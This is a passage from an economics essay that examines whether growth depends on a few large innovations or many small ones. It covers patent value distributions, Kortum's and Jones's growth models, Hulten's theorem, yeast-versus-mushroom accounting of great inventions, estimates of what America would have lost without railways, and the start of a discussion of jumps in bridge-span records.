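None of these studies measures what each innovation added to national productivity, and the available substitutes give different results. Silverberg and Verspagen estimate an exponent of about 0.7 for monetary value but between 3 and 5 for citations. If citations followed such a distribution throughout, the top 1% of patents would receive only 3–5% of all citations, and innovation by that measure would hardly depend on the most-cited patents.

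Citations probably understate the differences, since each one counts the same whether the later inventor relied on the earlier patent completely or barely. They can also be misleading. By 2018, Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent had received 10 citations, the first of them in 1956. A 2002 patent on a method of swinging on a swing, issued to a five-year-old, had received 11, several of them from patents on proteins that bind to DNA. Kelly and colleagues note that patent examiners had added many of these.

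Measuring an innovation's size by its monetary value has a different problem, because a patent's value to its owner depends on what the owner can earn, not on what everyone gains. A patent on a trivial improvement can be lucrative if it keeps competitors out. When Kelly and colleagues compare patents in the same field, granted to the same firm in the same year, one at the 90th percentile of importance is worth less than 0.5% more to its owner than one at the median. These values are estimated from share prices and surely contain a lot of noise, but the gap would probably be bigger if owners captured most of an invention's benefits. Still, private values are relevant to growth. In *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2012) valued patents by how the stock market reacted to news about them, and found that these values predict productivity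 and output for firms, industries and the whole economy.

The gap between private and social value could make true concentration either higher or lower than the samples suggest. If the inventors of widely useful technologies collect an unusually small share of the benefits, the largest innovations are even larger than they look. If the most lucrative patents mostly take profits from competitors, the largest innovations are smaller than they look. The benefits may also appear in a different industry from the one that did the research. *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (Griliches, 1998) gives the example of a new plough designed by a chemical company, which would raise productivity in farming.

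Leaving out unpatented improvements has a clearer effect, which is to overstate the top patents' share of the value of all innovation. Cornish steam engineers made some of the fastest progress of their time while patenting almost nothing, and a foreman who rearranges a workshop has nothing to patent. Suppose the top 10% of patents hold 88% of the value of patented inventions. If unpatented improvements are worth as much in total as patented ones, the top patents' share of the value of all innovation is only 44%, and if they are worth three times as much, it is 22%. Economists know little about which is closer to the truth, though at most of Hollander's rayon plants minor changes cut costs more than major ones did.

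## Whether unequal innovations make growth uneven

Average American income has grown steadily for 150 years, without the jumps one might expect if a few innovations were far larger than the rest. Economists have built models in which individual improvements are wildly unequal and total growth is still smooth. These models also help to show what it would take for a large innovation to be visible in national figures.

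### Kortum's search model

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), Kortum set out to explain why American research employment rose sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. His earlier working paper, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), derives the answer by treating research as a search in which researchers keep trying ideas for making a product. Each idea has a random productivity, and firms use only the best idea found so far.

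Suppose researchers have tried K ideas. Each is equally likely to be the best, whatever distribution the ideas come from, so the chance that the latest one sets a record is 1/K. The first 1,000 ideas produce about 7.5 records on average, and the next 1,000 add only 0.7. The number of records per year is the number of new ideas per year divided by K, which is the growth rate of K, g_K. Researchers therefore have to try more and more ideas each year to keep setting records at a steady rate.

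How much each new record improves on the last depends on how productivity is distributed across ideas. Kortum assumes a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an idea's productivity exceeds x is x^(−β). A new record is then better than the old one by the same percentage, on average, however advanced the product already is. Kortum proves that no other distribution has this property.

Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, reaches the growth rate by a shorter route. The best of K ideas, Z, tends to be near the level that only one idea in K exceeds:

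K × Z^(−β) ≈ 1, so Z ≈ K^(1/β)

growth of Z = g_K / β

A smaller β means a heavier tail and faster growth. Kortum's own facts give a rough estimate of β. A sixfold rise in 40 years is about 4.5% a year, so if K grew at that rate and TFP grew by 1–2% a year, β was between about 2 and 4.5. Kortum notes that statistical studies of how productivity responds to research imply a β above 10, but industrial research would then explain only 10–20% of productivity growth.

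### Jones's recipes

Jones finds it slightly uncomfortable to assume a Pareto distribution. Economists usually explain the Pareto distributions of incomes or city sizes as a result of growth, whereas Kortum has to assume one exists before growth begins. Jones shows that growth can occur without this assumption if new ideas are combinations of old ones.

In his model, ideas are recipes made from N ingredients. Each ingredient is either in or out, so there are 2^N possible recipes. Ten ingredients give 1,024 recipes, and twenty give more than a million. Most are useless, like the chicken ice cream that the economist George Akerlof is said to have raised as an objection. Jones lets their quality follow a distribution with a thin tail, such as the exponential, in which the chance of exceeding x is e^(−θx). The same reasoning as before gives

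2^N × e^(−θZ) ≈ 1, so Z ≈ N × ln 2 / θ

In Jones's model, the best recipe improves in proportion to the number of ingredients, so if researchers add ingredients at a steady percentage rate, productivity grows at that rate too. The equation of Koppl and colleagues, which Diamond criticised, also counts combinations but implies explosive growth. Growth stays steady in Jones's model because the supply of researchers limits the number of ingredients and the best recipe improves only with the logarithm of the number of recipes tried.

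The table shows how productivity grows in the long run for several distributions, based on Jones's results for how the best idea depends on the number of tries.

| Distribution of ideas | Number of tries grows by a steady percentage | Tries are all combinations of a steadily growing set of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | Steady percentage growth | Explosive growth |
| Lognormal | Percentage growth fades | Percentage growth keeps rising |
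| Exponential | Equal amounts each year | Steady percentage growth |
| Normal | Smaller amounts each year | Steady percentage growth, at half the rate |
| Gompertz (an even thinner tail) | Much smaller amounts each year | Equal amounts each year |

We therefore can't infer how heavy the tail is from steady percentage growth, because a heavy tail with few tries and a thin tail with very many tries can both produce it. The lognormal, which fits the value of patents well, produces it with a number of tries between the two. If TFP grows by equal amounts rather than equal percentages, as Philippon argues, an exponential tail would produce that without any combinations.

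A hundred ingredients can be combined into about 10^30 recipes, which may be too many for researchers to evaluate. Jones replies that people can dismiss most bad combinations at a glance, much as chess grandmasters ignore most lines of play. This seems reasonable for a combination like chicken ice cream but less so for drugs, where researchers often can't tell a good molecule from a bad one without testing it.

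### From one product to a thousand

The two models give similar growth rates but very different histories for a single product. In Kortum's model, if g_K is 4% and β is 2, a product has a 4% chance of a record each year, so it improves about once every 25 years. The teaching note *Innovation as a search process* shows that each record raises productivity by 1/(β−1) on average, which is 100% here.

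A doubling every 25 years would be growth of 2.8% a year, but a few enormous steps pull up that average. The median step is only 41%, while one in a hundred is more than tenfold. Growth compounds, so the right way to average it is to use logarithms. The logarithm of a step averages 1/β, or 0.5, which gives

average growth = 0.04 × 0.5 = 2% a year

variance = 0.04 × 2/β² = 0.02

The standard deviation is the square root of 0.02, or about 14 percentage points. In a typical 25-year period, this product improves in only one year, by a large amount.

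In an economy with 1,000 such products, where people spend the same amount on each and the records are independent, around 40 products set a record each year. Average growth is still 2%, but the standard deviation falls by a factor of the square root of 1,000, from 14 points to about 0.45. Over a decade, average annual growth would usually be between 1.7% and 2.3%. Kortum assumes infinitely many products, so the randomness disappears.

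Lowering β from 2 to 0.8, which makes the tail heavier, raises average growth to 5% a year and the standard deviation for one product to 35 points. Both are 2.5 times as large as before, so growth is no more uneven relative to its average. In this model, relative unevenness depends on how often records occur and how many products there are, but not on β.

In Jones's model, even a single product improves fairly smoothly. Suppose the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year and θ is 1. With 100 ingredients, the product sets about 1.4 records a year, each worth 1.4% on average. With 1,000 ingredients, it sets about 14 records a year, each worth 0.14% on average. Growth averages 2% a year in both cases, but its standard deviation falls from 2.4 percentage points to 0.8 because the steps are smaller and more frequent.

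Both models probably make single products look more regular than they are. They treat records as independent events, but Yin and Wang found that records in real technologies come in clusters. Clusters would make each product's progress more uneven, but this would still average out across products if their clusters came at different times.

### Where the averaging fails

Real products and firms are far from equal in size. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, works out how much this matters. If each firm's growth varies by the same amount and independently of the others, then

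variation in total growth = variation in one firm's growth × h

where h is the square root of the sum of the squares of each firm's sales as a share of GDP. Large American firms' growth varied by about 12 points a year. With a million equal firms, h would be one in a thousand, and GDP growth would vary by a negligible 0.012 points. But in 2008 the American h was 5.3%, about what one would get from 360 equal firms. This gives a variation of 0.63 points in TFP growth. In smaller economies one firm can be visible in the national figures. Gabaix cites an OECD estimate that Nokia contributed 1.6 percentage points of Finland's GDP growth in 2000.

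Gabaix finds that ups and downs specific to each of the 100 largest American firms explain about a third of the yearly variation in output growth. He separates them from economy-wide events by subtracting the average growth of large firms. He acknowledges that no method can fully rule out that the economy was moving the firms. The firms also grow and shrink for many reasons besides innovation, such as strikes and export contracts.

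If products were as unequal as American firms, the standard deviation of annual growth in the 1,000-product economy would rise from 0.45 percentage points to 0.75. Growth would vary more from year to year, but this couldn't produce long waves. The standard deviation of average growth over 30 years would be only about 0.14 points. Gordon's estimates of TFP growth for 1890–1920 and 1920–1970 differ by ten times as much.

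A technology common to many products could produce such waves, because averaging across products cancels only independent variation. Suppose 1% of the variance in each product's growth comes from a source that affects all products at once. The standard deviation of growth in an economy of 1,000 equal products then rises from 0.45 to about 1.5 percentage points. If the common share is 10%, it rises to 4.5 points, and adding more products hardly reduces it. A general purpose technology can therefore explain little of the variation in any one product's growth and still cause most of the variation in the economy's growth. This fits the broad speedup in American manufacturing in the 1920s.

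Innovations can also spread through supply chains. *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (2012) shows that independent shocks to single sectors make the whole economy volatile only if some sectors are much more important suppliers than others, either directly or through the firms they supply. Electricity is an obvious candidate.

Very heavy tails can also prevent averaging from smoothing growth, but only if total output rises in proportion to the size of each step. In the 1,000-product economy, a hundredfold improvement in one product raises total output by less than half a percent, because people still spend only a thousandth of their income on it. If output did rise in proportion, the variance would be infinite for any β of 2 or less. With β at 1.5, the average over 1,000 products would be only about ten times steadier than a single product, instead of 32 times.

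Sornette and Zajdenweber simulated an economy by drawing each year's return on a nation's research from a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.3, which they had estimated from film revenues. Growth averaged about 1% a year, but in most years the economy shrank slightly, and nearly all the growth came in a few bursts. The simulated series also seemed to contain business cycles, though nothing in the model causes them.

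American growth does not look like this. One reason for the difference may be that Sornette and Zajdenweber draw a single number for the whole country each year, which removes most of the averaging across products. They also count all the future benefits of a discovery in the year it is made. This is a poor description of when output rises, though it may be a sensible way to value research.

### How much one sector can add

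Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that a sector's size limits its effect on total productivity. In the form that Gabaix uses, his theorem is

growth of TFP = sum over firms of (sales / GDP) × growth of the firm's productivity

The weights are based on sales instead of value added because a more productive steelmaker gets more steel out of the iron and coal it buys, as well as out of its own workers. Firms sell to one another, so the weights add up to more than one. A sector with sales equal to 2% of GDP would have to raise its own productivity by about 50% in a year to raise national TFP by 1%.

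Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes. A large improvement may change the sector's share of spending, and the result depends on how easily people can substitute its product for others, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 1, spending shares stay fixed. Below 1, products are complements, and people spend a smaller share on a product as it gets cheaper, while above 1 they are substitutes and the share rises.

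The table shows how much total output rises when a sector that starts with 5% of spending becomes ten times, a hundred times or limitlessly more productive, if workers can move freely between sectors.

| Elasticity of substitution | Tenfold | Hundredfold | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 10% | 11% |
| 1 | 12% | 26% | No limit |
| 2 | 45% | 495% | No limit |

If products are good substitutes, one huge innovation can transform the economy. If they are complements, even an infinite improvement in this sector adds only 11% to total output. Both probably happen, the first within sectors and the second between them. Electric light is a good substitute for candles, so a breakthrough can take over the whole lighting market. But light is a poor substitute for food or medical care, so lighting's share of total spending then falls. We should therefore expect bigger jumps within sectors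 than in total output.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same idea to the tasks within production, which they call weak links. With an elasticity below 1, a single task can limit total output even if the output of every other task is unlimited. Jones illustrates weak links with the space shuttle Challenger, an example Conversable Economist also discusses. The failure of a rubber seal destroyed the shuttle in 1986, however well its other parts worked.

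Jones and Tonetti also explain why automation need not cause a jump. If machines improve gradually, firms switch from workers to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks they do. Jones and Tonetti calculate that 87% of TFP growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if firms had stopped automating tasks in 1950. That figure is rough, because they identified the tasks automated each year by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call heroic. The argument about switching fails for a machine that is much cheaper than a worker when it first goes on sale.

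Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extend Hulten's theorem to large changes. They find that the rising share of slow-growing bottleneck sectors took 20 percentage points off total US TFP growth between 1948 and 2014, or about 0.3 points a year. Complementarity between sectors reduces the gains from good shocks and increases the losses from bad ones. Allowing for these bottlenecks almost triples the estimated damage that the oil shocks of the 1970s did to world output.

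Weak links can also make growth more uneven. When one task holds back all the others, improving it can allow earlier improvements in the others to raise output. The redesign of American factories in the 1920s may be an example. In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy writes that if every research task is essential, an unusually large leap in automation one year would cause an unusually large leap in growth, though he expects such leaps to average out over time.

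### Slow adoption

Slow adoption can smooth out even a technology that improves every product at once, as it did in the Spread economy. Suppose an invention eventually raises economy-wide productivity by 20%. If every firm adopted it in the same year, growth that year would be 20 percentage points higher. But adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. If it takes 30 years to go from 10% to 90% of firms, the invention adds at most about 0.7 points to growth in any year.

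Rotemberg (2003), in *Stochastic Technical Progress, Smooth Trends, and Nearly Distinct Business Cycles*, built a model in which inventions arrive at random but spread at realistically slow rates. When he removed a smooth trend from the model's GDP series, what remained was largely unrelated to technical progress. Such a series would look like steady growth with business cycles around it, with no sign that inventions had arrived irregularly.

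Lippi and Reichlin, in *Diffusion of Technical Change and the Decomposition of Output*, argue that economists should stop modelling the trend in output as a random walk, in which each shock has its full effect immediately. When they fitted an S-shaped response to postwar American data, it matched the data about as well as the usual random walk did. Output data are therefore not much help in judging whether innovations arrive suddenly.

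Slow adoption makes deviations smaller but longer. If each gain in the 1,000-product economy arrived evenly over 25 years, the standard deviation of yearly growth would fall from 0.45 points to 0.09. If a tenth of the variance were common to all products, it would fall from 4.5 points to 0.9, but good and bad spells would last for decades. We would expect such an economy to produce something roughly like Gordon's wave. The tenth is only an illustration, since economists have no direct measurement of it, but it shows that a few broad technologies could produce long waves in growth without a sudden jump in any year.

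### What patent counts can show

Jones proposes using patent counts to test whether innovations are large or small. In Kortum's model, each record is a large percentage improvement, so a constant number of records per year is enough for steady growth. In Jones's model, records become smaller in percentage terms as the product improves, so steady growth requires more of them every year. If patents are a fair measure of records, a flat patent count supports the view that innovations are large, and a rising count supports the view that they are small.

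When Kortum was writing, patent counts looked flat. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. He also cites his work with Jonathan Eaton, which found no trend between 1952 and 1990 in the number of patents that France, Germany, Britain or the United States granted to its own residents. Of the countries they studied, only Japan had a clear increase.

The patent count has since risen sharply. In 2019 the American patent office granted 390,000 patents, 186,000 of them for inventions from the United States. Jones points out that in Kortum's model an increase like this would have made the economy grow about eight times as fast, which it hasn't. He thinks the total is the right number, because a country's growth depends on the ideas it uses, wherever they come from. Kortum left out foreign patents because American research did not produce them. He acknowledged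 that including them would have given a rising trend even then, so part of the disagreement is about whose patents to count.

Changes in patent law are a more obvious problem. Reforms since about 1980 may have led firms to patent things that they would once have left unpatented. Jones has three replies:

- Between 1950 and 1990, before most of the surge, patents increased in 121 of 129 technology classes, and the average growth rate across all classes was 3.6% a year.
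- The breakthrough patents that Kelly and colleagues identified from their text increased more than 20-fold over the twentieth century.
- Academic publications have grown by 3.3–4.4% a year since 1970, and patent law has little effect on those.

The breakthrough series supports Jones less than the total suggests, because it rises in waves. It stayed fairly level from 1950 to 1980, then increased about eightfold by 2002. Neither model predicts that pattern alongside steady income growth. Computers and electronics account for much of the increase, although breakthroughs in other fields still grew by 2.0% a year after 1950. As for publications, academics have career reasons to publish more papers whether or not they have more good ideas.

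Better patent data would still not show whether a rising patent count means that innovations are small or that there are more kinds of products to improve. Kortum's model has a fixed number of products, and the total number of patents is that number multiplied by g_K. If the number of products grew eightfold, so would the number of patents, but each product would still improve by a large step once every 25 years, and growth would be no faster. The increase in patents within most technology classes doesn't settle this, because a class such as computing contains many more products than it used to.

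Patents are also an imperfect measure of records. A patented invention has to be new, but it doesn't have to work better than everything before it, and many improvements are never patented. The rising counts are some evidence against the simplest form of Kortum's model, in which the set of products is fixed and the tendency to patent is constant, but they are weak evidence that most innovations are small.

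Jones's model also conflicts with some of the evidence. If the best ideas come from a thin tail, the percentage gap between the best and second-best ideas shrinks over time, so firms' profit margins and the productivity differences between products should shrink too. Jones accepts that this doesn't match what economists observe, and says his model needs a separate explanation for why firms and products remain so different. Measuring the percentage by which each record beats the last, and whether it falls as a technology matures, would be more informative than counting records.

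## How much growth great inventions account for

Economists have tried to measure how much of an economy's growth came from inventions such as electricity or the railways. Some add up productivity growth industry by industry to see where it came from. Others estimate how much poorer a country would have been without a particular invention. Their estimates differ widely, even for the same invention.

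### Yeast and mushrooms

In his 1998 presidential address to the American Economic Association, Harberger argued that growth usually has separate causes in scattered industries, like mushrooms, rather than one cause that raises productivity everywhere, like yeast. Napoletano, Roventini and Sapio, in *Yeast vs. Mushrooms*, report his finding that a small number of industries accounted for most of the fall in costs. The leading industries also kept changing. He associated the 1920s with cars and tyres, the 1930s with refrigerators and the 1940s with pharmaceuticals.

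To draw Harberger's diagram, economists rank industries by TFP growth, fastest first. The horizontal axis adds up the industries' shares of value added, which is the value of their output minus the materials they buy. The vertical axis adds up their contributions to total TFP growth. If every industry grows at the same rate, the result is a straight diagonal line. If a few industries supply most of the growth, the curve rises steeply and then flattens, and if some industries become less productive, it climbs above 100% before falling back. The "Harberger coefficient" summarises the shape:

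coefficient = area between the curve and the diagonal / total area under the curve

Suppose productivity grows by an average of 2% a year across five industries of equal size. If it grows by 2% in every industry, the coefficient is 0. If it grows by 10% in one and not at all in the others, the coefficient is 0.44. If it grows by 14% in one, does not change in three and falls by 4% in the fifth, the coefficient is 0.59. The coefficient also depends on how fast the economy is growing. If productivity growth in the last case were one percentage point higher in all five industries, the coefficient would fall to 0.49, even though the differences between their growth rates would be the same.

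Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2015), in *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, drew these diagrams for the American private economy. They found coefficients between 0.33 and 0.37 for 1899–1909, 1919–1929 and 1929–1941. The coefficient for 1909–1919 was 0.71, perhaps because the First World War distorted the figures. Manufacturing in the 1920s had the most yeast-like pattern, at 0.18. American growth in these years was therefore much more even than Harberger expected.

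Later growth looks more concentrated in particular industries. Inklaar and Timmer (2007), in *Of Yeast and Mushrooms*, studied seven rich countries between 1987 and 2003. They found that investment, including in computers, was spread fairly evenly across industries, but growth in total factor productivity (TFP) was much more localised. After 1995 TFP growth sped up and spread to more industries in the English-speaking countries, while in continental Europe it slowed and became more concentrated. The American coefficient, which is higher when growth is more concentrated, fell from 0.65 for 1987–1995 to 0.52 for 1995–2003. Inklaar and Timmer think the broadening may be a delayed effect of spending on things that make computers more useful. Some of it may be arithmetic, since faster growth lowers the coefficient even when the gaps between industries stay the same.

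Sweden industrialised with both steam and electricity. Prado (2014), in *Yeast or mushrooms?*, found that growth in Swedish manufacturing between 1869 and 1912 was mostly concentrated in certain industries ("mushrooms"), and concluded that steam was unlikely to have been a general purpose technology there. Growth became more even across industries ("yeast") in the last years before the First World War, when electricity was spreading fast. But Prado did not measure electricity's contribution, so Bakker and colleagues warn that the timing could be a coincidence.

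A yeast or mushroom pattern doesn't show whether progress was incremental or came in bursts. A yeast pattern could come from a single great invention that helps every industry equally, or from thousands of unrelated small improvements spread evenly across industries. A mushroom could be one major invention or many minor ones in the same industry. The diagram also compares only the start and end of a period, so it can't show whether the gains came suddenly.

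A general purpose technology can look like a mushroom, with TFP growth concentrated in a few industries. In the United States between 1995 and 2004, TFP growth in the small industry that made computers and communications equipment added 0.72 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Businesses throughout the economy were buying this equipment, but growth accountants record those purchases as investment, so a Harberger diagram for TFP would show only a narrow peak for the industry that made it.

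### The American account for 1899–1941

The 2017 study by Bakker and colleagues estimates how much growth came from Gordon's great inventions. Gordon never calculated this. The study covers 38 industries, which made up 78% of the private economy, and treats the rest as a remainder. Each industry's contribution is its TFP growth multiplied by its share of value added.

An industry's contribution to national growth in total factor productivity (TFP) depends as much on its size as on how fast its own TFP grows, so some of the largest contributions came from unglamorous industries. National TFP grew by 1.29% a year. Wholesale and retail trade contributed the most, at 0.22 percentage points, followed by the railways at 0.12. Cinemas and other entertainment had the fastest TFP growth, at 5.5% a year, but contributed only 0.03 points, less than the 0.08 points from farming, where TFP grew by just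 0.7% a year.

Bakker and colleagues then assigned industries to Gordon's four clusters. The electricity cluster covers utilities and makers of electrical machinery. The combustion engine cluster covers vehicles, local transport, and wholesale and retail trade. The chemicals cluster includes oil and rubber, and the communications cluster consists of telephones and entertainment.

| | 1899–1909 | 1909–1919 | 1919–1929 | 1929–1941 | 1899–1941 |
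|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth per year | 0.93% | 0.64% | 1.63% | 1.86% | 1.29% |
| Share from great-invention industries | 29% | 36% | 40% | 45% | 38% |
| Share without wholesale and retail trade | 5% | 35% | 32% | 18% | 21% |

Including trade nearly doubles the great inventions' share, to 38%. Gordon counts supermarkets as a consequence of the combustion engine, because customers drove to them and lorries supplied them. But trade also became more productive through chain stores, self-service and larger shops, which are partly new ways of organising a business. Nobody has measured how much of the gain required the car.

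The table leaves out spillovers to other industries. To estimate these for the 1920s, Bakker and colleagues compared 19 manufacturing industries and found that TFP growth sped up more where firms had added more electric motors per hour of work. For the 1930s they used a broader measure of equipment based on the great inventions. Counting spillovers raises the great inventions' share to 50% in the 1920s and about 55% in the 1930s.

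The spillover estimates are fragile. The link for the 1930s is weakly significant among the 19 manufacturing industries, and it disappears when the comparison covers the whole private economy. The estimate for electricity in the 1920s fell from 1.26 to 0.60 percentage points of yearly TFP growth in manufacturing between the two versions of the study.

A comparison between industries also misses any benefit that all of them received equally, as they would have if electricity acted like yeast. In the comparison for the 1920s, productivity growth would still have been about 2.4 percentage points a year faster in an industry that did not increase its motors per hour of work. Better schooling or the end of mass immigration may explain this increase, but so might electricity, if firms were learning to use motors they already had.

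Bakker and colleagues have some evidence against that possibility. They drew a separate diagram for the part of manufacturing growth that they could trace to electricity, and its coefficient was 0.30, compared with 0.18 for all manufacturing growth. Electricity's measured gains were less evenly spread than the total, so they can't explain why the total was so even. In the 2017 version, electricity, including its spillovers, accounts for only about 14% of TFP growth in the whole private economy during the 1920s.

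### What a share of 40% means

A share of just under 40% counts against the strongest version of Gordon's thesis, in which a few great inventions dominate growth. But it is still large for four clusters of industries that made up about 23% of value added, or 9% without trade. They contributed roughly twice as much as their size would suggest. American TFP rose by about 72% between 1899 and 1941. Without the great-invention industries' contribution, and with nothing else changed, it would have risen by about 40%.

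Gordon could also object that Bakker and colleagues stop in 1941, while in his account the fast growth lasted from 1920 to 1970. The great inventions' share rose in every period they studied, and national TFP growth continued to rise after the war, to 2.0% a year in 1948–1960 and 2.2% in 1960–1973, so the share may well have been higher in those decades.

Small improvements can't be credited with all of the other 60%, because it includes growth in industries that used the great inventions. Farmers bought tractors and pesticides, and making artificial fertiliser took vast amounts of electricity. But much of the growth in the great-invention industries came from refinement. The power companies' gains include many improvements to turbines and networks, and "chemicals" covers thousands of separate products. The 38% is the share of growth in industries built around great inventions, and the share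 those inventions caused could be much higher or much lower.

Comparing shares of growth can also be misleading when growth in the rest of the economy changes. Between 1974 and 2012, industries that produced information technology contributed 0.43 percentage points a year to American TFP growth outside farming, slightly less than the 0.49 points the great inventions had contributed. But their share of growth was higher, at 54%, because TFP growth in everything else had fallen by more than half.

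Crafts's figure for steam in Britain is similarly modest, at most about 0.3 percentage points a year, even though it includes investment in steam-powered equipment. At that peak rate, steam would have taken 60 years to raise output per worker by a fifth. Neither account can show what people would have done without the inventions.

### America without railways

Economists have studied that question most thoroughly for American railways. Fogel estimated a social saving of about 5% of GDP for all freight, but later economists usually compare their results with his narrower figure of 2.7%, calculated from farm products. He regarded social savings as an upper limit because people would have shipped less if shipping had cost more, so they would have lost less than the full extra cost of shipping the same amount.

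The freight rates that Fogel used show that railways made the most difference away from rivers. Hornbeck (2025), in *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments*, gives the cost of moving a ton one mile as 0.63 cents by rail, 0.49 cents by river and 23.1 cents by wagon. A town on a river would have lost little without railways, but a farmer 40 miles from the river would have paid $9.24 a ton to reach the boat by wagon, enough to send the same ton more than 1,400 miles by rail.

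Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, allowed for people and businesses moving when transport costs change. They measured each county's "market access", which adds up the people in all other counties but gives less weight to those who are expensive to reach. They estimated how much farmland rose in value as the expanding railways improved access, then calculated how much value it would have lost without the railways. The annual loss came to 3.2% of GDP, close to Fogel's figure.

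Both estimates assume that markets are efficient, so that the last dollar a business spends on labour or materials produces a dollar's worth of output. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, dropped this assumption after studying census data on manufacturing. In the average county, manufacturers spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of revenue. If doubling a firm's inputs doubles its output, an extra dollar of spending would have produced about $1.25 of goods. Firms may have forgone this spending because producing less let them charge higher prices, or because they could not borrow.

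Railways let firms reach more customers, so firms bought more inputs. Each extra dollar of inputs produced a gain that doesn't appear in freight costs or land values. Hornbeck and Rotemberg find that these gains account for nearly all of the railways' effect on manufacturing productivity. They find little sign that firms got better at turning the same inputs into output.

| Estimate for 1890 | Loss without railways | Main assumption |
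|---|---|---|
| Fogel | 2.7% of GDP | People ship the same goods by water and wagon |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | 3.2% of GDP | People and businesses move, and markets are efficient |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, population fixed | 5.5%, plus Fogel's 2.7% | Production moves, and extra inputs are worth more than they cost |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, population can fall | 26.7% | As above, but people leave or never come until wages are as high as they really were |

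Most of the highest estimate comes from multiplying three numbers. The average gap between what inputs produced and what they cost was 0.132 of revenue. In the model, the country without railways uses about two thirds less of every input, a fall of 1.11 in logarithms. Total sales were 1.6 times GDP, because firms sell to one another. The product is 0.234, which corresponds to a loss of about 21%. The rest of the estimate comes from production also shifting away from the counties with the largest gaps.

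If the gaps were zero, only Fogel's kind of saving would remain. If they existed only in manufacturing, the loss would be 16.5%. The assumption about population matters even more. In the 26.7% case, the United States of 1890 has 66% fewer people, which puts its population between the actual levels of 1840 and 1870. If the only people missing were immigrants and their white American-born children, about a third of the population, the loss would be 14%.

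The 26.7% is a loss of total output in a country with a much smaller population. Workers there are assumed to earn the same real wages as before, so the figure doesn't measure the railways' effect on living standards. If the population stays fixed instead, productivity without railways falls by only 5.5%, but workers are about a third worse off because they crowd into the areas near water and pay more for goods.

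Fogel's reasoning, like Hulten's theorem, ties an invention's effect to the size of the sector that uses it, and it fails when other sectors produce too little. Hornbeck and Rotemberg seem right that social savings are not an upper limit. The gaps they measured are not unusually large, since the gap in American manufacturing in 1997 was about 0.3. But their much larger estimate partly reflects how badly markets worked, and the same railways would have been worth about 3% of GDP in an efficient economy.

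Hornbeck and Rotemberg's results also weaken the argument that great inventions are dispensable because they have close substitutes. Fogel had proposed a network of extra canals that could have been built instead of railways. They find that productivity would still have been 23.5% lower with those canals and no railways, so the canals would have recovered only 12% of the loss. However, all of these estimates keep the rest of technology as it was in 1890. Without railways, engineers might have worked harder on steam-powered road vehicles, or they might have had less reason to improve steelmaking.

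The railways were worth about 12 years of productivity growth at the rate of American manufacturing in that era, even on the highest estimate, and little more than one year on Fogel's estimate.

### Who makes the improvements

Bakker and colleagues credit an educated workforce, industrial research and strong competition for improvements across many American industries before 1941, when great inventions may have supplied less than half of growth. German and British firms had access to many of the same technologies, but German manufacturers' output per hour fell from 60% of the American level in 1909 to 45% in 1936. American firms were quicker to scrap old machinery, and leading firms could quickly lose their lead. Ford's share of the car market fell from 56% to 19% between 1921 and 1940, while General Motors' share rose from 12% to 48%.

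"Creative destruction" occurs when a firm improves on a rival's product and takes over its market. In *How Destructive is Innovation?* (2016), Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow estimated how much growth comes from it. They used employment records for nearly all private American firms outside farming between 1983 and 2013. Those records don't show innovations, so the economists built a model in which firms gain workers when their products improve and lose them when rivals do better.

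In the model, creative destruction causes large changes in employment because a firm gains or loses whole products, while improvements to a firm's own products mostly cause small changes. The data contain many more small changes than creative destruction alone would produce, but also more large losses than a model without it would produce. About 6% of large firms closed each year, compared with 8% of small firms, although the large firms had about 16 times as many workers. Large firms would almost never close if size came only from having more products and firms closed only when rivals had taken every one.

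Garcia-Macia and colleagues conclude that creative destruction accounted for about a quarter of productivity growth. Most of the rest came from established firms improving their own products, and entirely new products mattered less. They also estimate that the role of creative destruction shrank, with the share of products that a rival improved in a five-year period falling from 31% in 1983–1993 to 23% in 2003–2013. These findings are a problem for growth models such as Aghion and Howitt's, in which firms advance only by displacing one another.

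With the degree of substitution between products that Garcia-Macia and colleagues use in their simulations, the estimates imply that every product was improved by some firm in each five-year period, by an average of roughly 7–11%. This does not clearly support the view that growth comes from small improvements, because the model allows each product only one improvement per period. A 7% improvement could therefore represent one important invention or dozens of minor changes.

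The job records show who made an improvement, but not how large it was or where the idea came from. An established firm can make a radical change to its own product, and a newcomer can displace a rival with a slightly better one. A supermarket chain that installs barcode scanners counts as an established firm improving its own service, even though the improvement depends on the computer.

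## Whether the performance of single technologies jumps

Performance records, such as the fastest crossing of the Atlantic, give the date and size of each improvement, which patents and employment data do not. Researchers can look for jumps by comparing each new record with the trend before it, counting how many attempts people make between records, or measuring how much of the improvement falls in a single year. A technology can look jumpy by one of these measures and smooth by another.

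### Jumps measured in years

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years earlier it came than it would have on the earlier trend. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa 2020) uses suspension bridges as an example. The longest span grew by 388 metres in 103 years, from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929. Two years later, the George Washington Bridge in New York opened with a span of 1,067 metres. At the earlier rate, that gain of 503 metres would have taken about 134 years.

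years ahead of trend = 503 / (388/103) − 2 ≈ 132

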